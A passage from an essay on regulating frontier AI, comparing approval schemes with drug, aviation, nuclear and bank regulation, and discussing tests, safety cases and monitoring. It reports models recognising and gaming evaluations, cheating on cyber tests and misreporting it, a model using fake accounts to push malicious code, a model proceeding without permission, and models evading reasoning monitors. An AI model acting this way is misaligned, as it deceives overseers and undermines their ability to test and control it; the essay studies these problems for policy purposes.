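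| A firm that spends $600 million a year trains a mediocre model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The company threshold gives sensible results in the first and third cases, and it is easy to check. Like the compute thresholds, it doesn't cover the start-up. It also doesn't determine what the regulator should approve, and Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open which duties should follow. One workable approach would be to use spending to decide which companies need approval, and then require approval for particular decisions, such as starting a large training run, giving staff wide use of a new model, or releasing it.

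### How much does a passed test prove?

Drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for. Liver damage, for example, is a common side effect, and researchers have established ways to measure it and estimate its probability. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for frontier models. Testers try to provoke bad behaviour, but they tend to look for failures that somebody has already imagined.

Even a good test for a known danger leaves some doubt. Suppose that 5% of new frontier models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and 10 of those pass. Of the 950 safe models, 855 pass. A model that passes therefore has a 10 in 865 chance of being dangerous, or about 1.2%, down from 5% before the test.

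Now suppose that dangerous models often recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it catches only 30% of them. Then 35 dangerous models pass along with the 855 safe ones, and a model that passes has a 3.9% chance of being dangerous. The regulator learns very little from a pass, although it looks the same as before.

Adding a second test may help less when a model can detect that it is being tested. If two tests each catch 80% of dangerous models and their mistakes are independent, a model that passes both has only a 0.3% chance of being dangerous. But a model that detects one test will probably detect a similar one, so both may miss the danger for the same reason. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a patient's liver reacts to a drug the same way inside and outside a trial.

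Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness", and it is now very common. When the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

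A model may suspect a test and still do exactly what it would have done otherwise, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that 96% of the results are worthless. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring the problem. Its investigators examined the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5.

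But cheema reasonably complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A regulator would need that estimate to know whether a test's real detection rate is closer to 80% or 30%.

This uncertainty has already made one set of results hard to interpret. In an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether those models had improved or had noticed they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the regulator had to decide on approval from those results, it would have to choose between two explanations that lead to opposite decisions.

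Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and caught all five cheating, for example by looking up answers online or probing the evaluation software. When the researchers asked, the models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time. A model that cheats on a hacking test might fail a safety threshold because of a skill it doesn't have.

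Better access would make some of these errors easier to find. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testers can no longer rely on a model's answers alone to detect deception, and need to examine its inner workings too. Apollo's business is testing models, so it has an interest in more access, but the evidence on evaluation awareness supports its argument. It is less clear how well the deeper methods work. AISI read models' written reasoning but still missed some of the cheating, because some models wrote very little about the steps in question.

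### Who can see the tests and the training?

A company would find it hard to run a secret drug trial. It must register the molecule and recruit hospitals and patients, and insurers are unlikely to pay for an unapproved drug. By contrast, an AI developer can train and test a model in a data centre without involving anyone who would have to report it.

In 2026 outsiders got access to the leading developers' internal information mostly by invitation. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, sensitive internal data and let it interview researchers. METR reached its own conclusions, but the company redacted much of the published report. McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*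 (2026). AISI can test some models before release, but Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that it can neither approve nor ban them.

The same difficulty affects promises to slow down. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed a large training run by at least six weeks, and called on Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one.

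A law could make AI development much easier to observe. Drug trials are easy to observe partly because regulators made them so, and bank supervisors receive hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter. Carpenter and Ezell cite more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies in 2022. With even a small fraction of that staff, a regulator could place people inside every frontier developer.

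The regulator would still have to find developers who didn't come forward. A very large training run needs so much equipment and electricity that the authorities or companies that rent out computing power may notice it. But Kaplan's disclosure suggests that smaller runs can produce strong models, which backslashN calls bad news for international agreements that depend on tracking computers. Nesov replied that the effect on such agreements depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities require. If the most capable models still need 10²⁶ operations or more, inspectors can concentrate on the largest data centres for a while.

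Enforcement also has to cover models that never go on sale. A failed drug usually harms nobody because it goes unused, but thieves or the developer's staff can still use a failed model. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised internal use first among the challenges to its proposal.

### Delay, small firms and the reach of the rules

*Certified Safe* argues for approval on the grounds that there are few frontier models, that their developers build them in similar stages, and that the public can't otherwise learn what the companies know. Its procedure is based mainly on how aircraft types are certified. The regulator would authorise training, agree on requirements and tests with the developer during training, check the results, and set the conditions for release. The proposal cites a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, but a collision over Washington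 killed 67 people in January 2025. Aircraft regulators can also learn from millions of separate flights a year, an advantage that the regulator of one widely shared AI model would lack.

Whether approval is worth the delay depends partly on how many dangerous models the test catches. Suppose the thousand firms that use Larkspur would together gain $1 billion a year from its successor, and that a dangerous successor would cause a $10 billion loss. Testing takes two months, and a model that fails waits another six months while its developer fixes it. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models, approval is worthwhile, because it prevents a 4% chance of the loss, worth $400 million, and the delays cost about $234 million on average. If the test catches only 30%, the benefit falls to $150 million and the delays still cost about $222 million on average, so approval costs more than it saves.

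Some critics fear that delay would also let China take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn partly from models that American companies release, so if those companies held each model back for six months, Chinese developers would have to wait for it too, and the gap might not shrink. This reasonably answers the objection to delaying release, provided that nobody steals the models in the meantime. Delaying training would shrink the American lead, though ChinaTalk doubts that it would eliminate it.

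European drug regulation offers some further reassurance. Europe long had looser requirements than the United States, but according to Carpenter and Ezell, it moved towards the stricter American approach rather than pulling American standards down, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. But drug firms wanted to sell in both markets, and a government that wants a military advantage from AI has no such reason to copy another country's safety rules.

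Small firms may struggle to pay for the required tests, which usually cost much more than the regulator's decision. A high spending threshold would exempt most of them. Approval is easiest to run when an industry has only a few large firms, but critics worry that approval will keep it that way. If training becomes cheap enough for hundreds of firms to build dangerous models, it will no longer be safe to exempt the small ones, and there may be too many firms to review.

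The objection about scope is harder to answer. The FDA approves a drug for stated uses, and doctors and pharmacists then control who gets it. Larkspur could both sort loan applications and write software, and no profession controls access to it. A regulator could never finish reviewing everything it might do. The regulator could instead review only a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and leave lending errors to the bank supervisor. That would be manageable, but an approved model would be "safe" only in a narrow sense that many users might misunderstand.

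Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could begin with lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, and learn from them how to run an approval system. Drug regulation developed much this way over most of a century. But they acknowledge that the method has a problem with the most severe risks. The sulfanilamide disaster killed about a hundred people, and Congress changed the law within a year. The first disaster from a frontier model could be so large that the lesson would come too late to help.

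## How can a regulator judge safety when testing cannot prove it?

Aircraft regulators expect any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No test programme can show that an aircraft meets this standard. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. If each flight hour counts as a trial, showing a rate below one in a billion with that confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

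Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), for a standard of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy of a system that just met this standard would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

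Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what people can infer from a clean record. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000 hours. Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't help enough, because the bugs that cause failures most often appear first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The developer's track record adds little too. If all ten of a firm's previous products succeeded and nothing else is known, the next one still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

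Developers can test AI models quickly and in parallel, which is an advantage over aircraft. Suppose the developer of Larkspur, the imaginary frontier model from earlier sections, runs it through three million simulated conversations and none ends in serious harm. The rate of serious harm is then probably below one in a million. But if customers have 100 million conversations with Larkspur every day, that result is compatible with 100 cases of serious harm a day.

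Even this bound holds only if the test conversations are a fair sample of the real ones. They won't be if attackers search for the worst inputs or if Larkspur behaves better when it recognises a test. The count must also restart whenever the developer retrains the model, because fixing one fault can introduce another. A regulator therefore needs other grounds for confidence, such as how the developer built the system, what would limit the damage if it failed, and whether the reasoning about both is sound.

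### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

Before an airline can fly a new kind of aircraft, the manufacturer needs a type certificate, which covers the design and therefore every aircraft built to it. The manufacturer and the regulator (in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA) first agree which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets them. Engineers then list the ways each function could fail and classify each failure by severity.

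| Severity class | Typical result | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit from accident records. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Officials then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, so they limited each to one in a billion flight hours. The hundred was a guess, but the resulting limit is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10%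 chance of one such failure over 30 years.

Engineers can estimate the probability that hardware will fail from the measured failure rates of its parts. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures come from design mistakes, so there is no comparable rate to look up. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the main standard for airborne software as giving no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements taken during development, because no available method produced results that deserved confidence. The standard instead specifies the work developers must do, requiring more review, testing and independent checking when the possible failure is worse.

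Regulators check the developer's effort because they can't measure the system's safety directly, and some have admitted this. Johnson and Butler report in *Design for Validation* that the British authority certified the Airbus A320, an airliner with computerised flight controls, while admitting that it could not fully verify the software. The A320 became one of the most common airliners in the world. But engineers could write down in advance what its software had to do, which they can't do for a general-purpose AI model.

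The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every detail of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. This arrangement failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. When the sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

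Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within a few seconds. Had Boeing classified it as "catastrophic", the rules would not have let MCAS depend on a single sensor. The House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) revealed that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing also gave MCAS about four times as much control over the tail as it had first planned, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

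After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

Delegation had worked for decades, and a regulator of frontier AI would probably need some of it too. The worst mistake was letting the manufacturer choose the severity class based on an assumption that nobody outside the company had tested. In 2020 Congress barred the FAA from delegating checks on critical design features until the agency's own staff had reviewed the assumptions about how pilots would react.

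AI developers make a similar choice when they assign a model to a risk class. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for AI self-improvement, and that the company said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. A developer that put such a model one class too low could skip many of the later checks without breaking any of its own rules.

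### Nuclear plants and failures with a shared cause

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem, since they could not run thousands of reactors to see how often one melts down. In the 1970s they began using probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into smaller failures that have happened often enough to count, then combines their probabilities.

One common tool is the fault tree, a diagram with an accident at the top and the combinations of failures that would cause it below. Suppose a reactor will overheat if it loses all electric power. It loses all power only if the grid fails, which happens once in 20 years, and both emergency generators fail to start. If each generator fails to start one time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000, so the reactor loses all power once in 200,000 years.

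But sometimes one cause, such as a flood or a bad batch of fuel, stops both generators. If shared causes account for just 5% of each generator's failures, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 1,700, and most of that chance comes from the shared causes.

| Average time between total losses of power | Failures all independent | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two generators | 200,000 years | 34,000 years |
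| Three generators | 20 million years | 40,000 years |

A third generator makes the plant a hundred times safer if the generators fail independently, but hardly helps if they don't. In that case, the money would be better spent on moving one generator uphill. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection and the tsunami that followed knocked out all but one of the plant's emergency diesel generators.

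The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares such results with numerical goals. Under its 1986 policy, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. Its staff also use a working goal of less than one case of reactor core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. In the two-generator example, loss of power would use up 5% of that allowance if failures were independent, and about 30% with the shared cause.

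The world's record has been worse than the American goal. By the end of 2011, the cores of at least five commercial reactors had melted in around 14,500 reactor-years, or about one per 2,900 reactor-years. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because four of the five were outside the United States and one of those, at Chernobyl, had a design that no American regulator would have licensed. But three of the five melted because of the same tsunami, and an assessment most easily misses shared causes of this kind. Its estimate of the total risk is therefore less trustworthy than its ranking of the plant's weak points.

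The same mistake is easy to make with AI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, meant to reduce the company's reliance on any one layer. Suppose a model must get past three safeguards to do harm, and each misses one attempt in ten. If the safeguards fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. But if one trick defeats all three, and the model uses it in one attempt in 50, about one attempt in 48 succeeds, which is about 21 times as many.

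Such tricks are plausible. In OpenAI's own tests, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, and in some of them it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model with both abilities could weaken both the tests and the monitoring. Software engineers met a similar problem when they had separate teams write the same program, hoping that the versions would fail at different times. Littlewood and Strigini report that this improved reliability much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

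A regulator could still set a numerical limit for AI, such as a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe for each developer. It would have to allow for the risks adding up, since five developers at the limit would together pose a risk of about 1 in 2,000 a year. The greater difficulty is that the models change every few months, so nobody can count how often the smaller failures happen, as engineers can with generators. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using risk limits mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and basing actual decisions on the capabilities. That seems right for now, because a developer that had to report a probability below 1 in 10,000 could probably find assumptions that produced one.

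### A safety case for Larkspur

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries later adopted it. The developer chooses how to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes a safety case, which assesses one system, from the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which set policy for the whole company.

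Suppose Larkspur's developer wants its engineers to use the model to write software for the next six months. In its safety case, the developer mainly claims that Larkspur is very unlikely to work secretly against the company in that time. It argues that a tendency to sabotage would have to come from somewhere in training, and would show up in tests, early use or the model's reasoning. The company has looked in all these places and found no sign of one. The four supporting claims below are adapted from ones that Apollo Research, the testing firm from the previous section, agreed in November 2026 to assess inside OpenAI, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The evidence in this example is invented.

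| Claim | Evidence | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward sabotage | Staff and AI tools reviewed the training tasks and removed those that rewarded cheating | Reviewers miss things, and a model can learn a habit that nobody meant to teach |
| Strong tests do not provoke sabotage | Testers tried 20,000 times without success | At best this shows a rate below about 1 in 6,700, and Larkspur may have recognised the tests |
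| Larkspur has not attempted sabotage in early use | Two months of records contain no alarms | The records contain only what the monitors noticed |
| Monitors would notice an attempt | They caught 97 of 100 attempts that the company staged with an older model | Larkspur may hide its reasoning better than the older model did |

The last claim is the weakest, but others depend on it. Two months without alarms mean very little if the monitors don't work, and the test results partly depend on monitors too. The four pieces of support are therefore closer to two independent ones. The staged attempts don't settle whether the monitors work, because they show only that the monitors catch an older model that was told to misbehave.

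A reviewer who spotted this could ask for better monitors, but it might help more to ask for a safety case that relies more on limits around the model and less on guesses about its intentions. For example, the company could cut off Larkspur's internet access and have people approve every change to important systems, so that an undetected attempt could do less damage. Without a written argument, the reviewer might have seen only a long list of reassuring test results.

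Over time, published AI safety cases have used several kinds of argument. In a 2024 template, the UK's AISI argued that a model was too weak to do serious harm in cyberattacks, which gets harder to argue as models improve. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) allows for a capable model that may be hostile. In its hypothetical example, one team makes a model try to steal data while another tries to stop it. The developer must then show that the first team brought out the model's full abilities, that the defences will work at least as well in real use, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious.

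In another 2025 sketch, Buhl and colleagues at AISI try to show that a model is honest because its training included debates against a copy of itself. This approach is more ambitious because it would remove the need to assume the worst, but it relied on unfinished research.

Those were all sketches or templates. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, from October 2025, made a similar argument about a model already in use, Claude Opus 4. It concluded that the risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR, the non-profit evaluator, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with every step of the argument. This is roughly how a safety case should work, except that Anthropic had released the model months earlier.

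Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, think most researchers who write AI safety cases misunderstand the method. Engineers start a safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly written theirs about finished models, and have argued that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because of thousands of engineering decisions made before the test flights. This criticism is persuasive, and the arithmetic at the start of the section supports it. However, engineers know which design decisions make a wing stronger, while AI developers often don't know which training decisions make a model trustworthy, and starting the safety case earlier won't by itself give them that knowledge.

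### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI began to apply safety cases to training in the autumn of 2026. In July, a hack had involved its models and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* treats the hack as one of several incidents caused by misaligned AI agents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

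*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives the fullest account of the steps. The training team writes the argument, which must cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another employee then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team must answer it. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto. The training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alarm in time. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument, and the company must be ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a flaw that undermines it.

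These guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release. In the research stage, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Later, it relies more on the model's own training and on controls on the wider system. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

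OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes hold a model back. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because, according to its head of safety systems, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* welcomes the decision. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a normal product choice because users would not have liked the model. The company would face a harder test if customers wanted a model that the safety case did not support.

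thezvi also doubts that everything on OpenAI's list would add up to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, partly because a list covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of. The November process does answer some of Feakins and colleagues' criticism, since it begins during training and continues through each stage. Its main weakness as a regulatory procedure is that OpenAI's own people write the argument, attack it and decide whether it is good enough. Outside assessors such as Apollo Research can test parts of it, but they have no veto.

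### When firms write their own rules

A law can require a firm to plan for its own risks and have officials check both the plan and whether the firm follows it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* and compared it with two more familiar kinds of rule. One requires particular equipment or methods, and the other sets a result, such as a limit on pollution, and leaves the method to the firm. Food safety is a typical example of management-based regulation. A fish processor has to work out where contamination could enter, set limits for those points, monitor them and keep records.

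Coglianese and Lazer concluded that management-based rules are most useful when firms differ too much for one method to suit them all and the government can't easily measure results. When every firm should do the same thing, the regulator can simply require it, and when inspectors can measure the harm cheaply, the regulator can set a limit and penalise firms that exceed it. Management-based rules also draw on what firms know about their own risks.

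*Leashes, Not Guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies this to AI. It argues that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed barriers, and that regulators should use something more like a dog's leash, which allows movement but needs a person to hold the other end. This is convincing for AI in general, which includes everything from self-driving cars to recruitment software. It applies less obviously to the handful of frontier developers, who build similar models in similar ways. For them, the stronger reason to use a leash is that catastrophes are too rare for a clean record to prove much, so nobody can measure their safety by results.

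Governments have begun to use this approach. California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice both make developers write down how they manage severe risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's risk plan fits both.

Fixed rules are still better for some precautions. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and its guidelines suggest keeping records of what AI agents do in storage that nobody can later alter. If these precautions are right for one developer, they are probably right for all of them, and an inspector could check them without understanding the developer's whole theory of safety. But a rule requiring every developer to monitor its models' written reasoning could do harm if models learned to hide their intentions. Firms might keep spending money on a monitor that had stopped working, because a regulation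 can take longer to change than a plan.

When management-based regulation fails, it is usually because the plan has become paperwork, which safety engineers call "paper safety". The best-known case is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left more than 40% of the hazards they identified unresolved.

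Larger samples also show some evidence of decay. Lori Bennear (2007) studied American states that made factories write plans to reduce toxic chemicals. Factories in these states cut their releases more than factories elsewhere, but the difference lasted only about six years. Firms may have made the easy improvements first, or they may have stopped taking the plans seriously once officials had accepted a few of them.

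Safety plans are especially likely to become mere paperwork when catastrophes are rare, because careless and careful plans produce the same record until something goes wrong. Officials may then check only that a plan exists and has the right headings. Feakins and colleagues report a related worry from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to find reasons that it is. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of gathering evidence throughout development.

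Some AI researchers have proposed pairing each safety case with a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. OpenAI's written dissent is a version of the idea that takes less work. It would be more useful if the dissenter worked for the regulator, or at least had a career that didn't depend on the training team's goodwill.

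A regulator can also make a plan easier to check by requiring it to include predictions. Larkspur's developer might have to state how many false alarms its monitors will raise each month, how quickly staff will answer them, and what share of staged attacks the monitors will catch. Inspectors could then stage their own attacks without warning. If the developer predicted 97% and the monitors caught 60%, the regulator would know the plan was wrong without waiting for a catastrophe.

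## How do financial regulators watch for failures that spread?

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, and it takes the first losses. A bank with $100 billion in assets and $95 billion in debts has $5 billion in capital, so it can lose $5 billion and still repay everyone. Before the 2008 crisis, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank had enough capital for its own risks. The system can be unsound even when every bank passes that check, because a bank that protects itself may hurt the others.

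Suppose twenty banks each have $100 billion in the same kind of mortgage bond and $5 billion in capital, and each needs capital of at least 5% of its assets. If the bonds lose 1% of their value, each bank has $99 billion in bonds and $4 billion in capital, or about 4%. To get back to 5%, it can sell $19 billion of bonds and repay debt. A single bank could probably do this without moving the price much, but twenty banks would be selling $380 billion of bonds at once. If this fire sale pushes the price down another 2%, each bank's capital drops to $2.4 billion, and it has to shrink to $48 billion in assets, less than half its original size.

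Debts between banks pass on losses more directly. If one of the twenty has lent $6 billion to another bank that fails and repays nothing, the lender loses all its capital and may be unable to pay its own creditors.

Microprudential supervisors, who oversee single firms, treat a fall in bond prices as an outside event and ask whether a bank could survive it. Macroprudential supervisors, who oversee the whole financial system, also consider that banks may cause part of the fall by selling bonds. The two approaches can lead to opposite instructions. A microprudential supervisor would be happy for a bank to sell bonds, while a macroprudential supervisor would rather banks raised new capital, because that doesn't push down bond prices.

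### Scores and plans for failure

After the crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, created a score to identify banks whose failure could do worldwide damage. It has five equally weighted categories: size, links with other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and activity across borders. In each category, a bank's score is its share of the total for a sample of large banks. A bank whose five scores average 1.3% or more goes on a public list and must hold extra capital.

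For example, a bank with 4% of the sample's total for size, 3% for links, 5% for services that are hard to replace, 4% for complexity and 2% for cross-border activity scores 360. It needs extra capital equal to 2% of its risk-weighted assets, or $20 billion if those assets total $1 trillion. The surcharge starts at 1% and can reach 3.5%, to make failure less likely at banks whose failure would do more damage.

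The score measures each bank's share of the total, so it cannot show whether the whole system is becoming more dangerous. If every bank doubled its debts to the others, no bank's score would change.

The largest banks must also plan for their own failure. In the United States, a resolution plan, or "living will", explains how a bank could go through bankruptcy quickly without stopping the payments and lending that others depend on. In 2016 American regulators found the plans of five large banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, not credible and made the banks revise them. But a plan for one bank's failure may be hard to use in a panic. When Credit Suisse nearly failed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, largely because they feared that using the plan would set off a wider crisis.

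### The 2009 stress test

A stress test estimates whether a bank would survive a specified severe scenario. In February 2009, when investors didn't know which American banks would survive the recession, regulators began testing the 19 largest at the same time. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), these firms held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. Each estimated its losses over two years in a recession deeper and longer than most forecasters expected, and supervisors checked the estimates against their own. To pass, a bank had to end 2010 with capital of at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets, including at least 4% in common shares.

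All 19 firms had met the legal minimums at the end of 2008. They would lose about $600 billion in the severe scenario, including 9.1% of the value of their loans, a higher loss rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. Ten would fall short, by a total of $185 billion. Asset sales, restructuring and better earnings than the scenario assumed had already provided about $110 billion of this, leaving $75 billion to raise. The ten firms had a month to write a plan and about six months to carry it out.

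The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the exercise in *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010). It found that nine of the ten raised the capital privately, while the tenth, the car-finance company GMAC, got money from the Treasury. Losses in 2009 were generally below half of the two-year estimate, although credit card losses were slightly above half. Bankers, regulators and rating agencies told GAO that publishing the method and results had strengthened confidence.

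Some observers warned GAO that publicly revealing a bank's weakness could cause a run on it if the government had no money ready. In 2009, the Treasury promised to supply capital to any of the 19 banks that couldn't raise it themselves.

The test applied the same recession to all the banks, so it revealed their shared exposure to falling house prices. It did not calculate the further losses they would cause one another in a fire sale. However, it set each bank's target as a dollar amount of capital, which gave the bank less reason to meet the target by cutting its lending.

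### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

An earlier American stress test failed completely. By 2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. A 1992 law created an agency to supervise them and directed it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. The agency took almost a decade to finish the test. When it came into force in 2002, a group of prominent economists concluded that the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard.

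Both companies passed by a wide margin in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force, up to June 2008. The government took control of them that September, and the rescue eventually cost $187.5 billion.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. The agency had fitted its model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lenders had since changed how they chose borrowers. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted at four to five times the rate the model predicted. The test's scenario was also too mild. It had house prices rising for the first two and a half years and then falling by 11%, whereas the real fall was 18%.

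Refitting the model to new data every quarter would alone have made its forecasts much better. With that change and a few extra facts about borrowers, such as credit scores, the test would have revealed a shortage of capital a year earlier. If the scenario had also used the real fall in house prices, the test would have revealed the shortage at the end of 2006, almost two years before the rescue.

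Frame and his co-authors don't consider the mild scenario a flaw in itself, since a test severe enough to rule out every failure could cost more than it saved. The outdated model is harder to defend. One likely reason it was outdated is that the law required the agency to publish the whole model, down to individual parameters, so any important change meant a slow public process. The test also ignored new business, and loans from 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage.

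Regulators could easily repeat both mistakes with AI. A regulator that fixed its tests in law in 2026 might still be using them on the models of 2030, after developers had had years to train models on them. To prevent this, it could publish its general method and keep the current test questions secret. A regulator would repeat the mistake of ignoring new business if it tested only the ways people use a model today, since they may give it far more authority next year.

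### MetLife and the label "systemically important"

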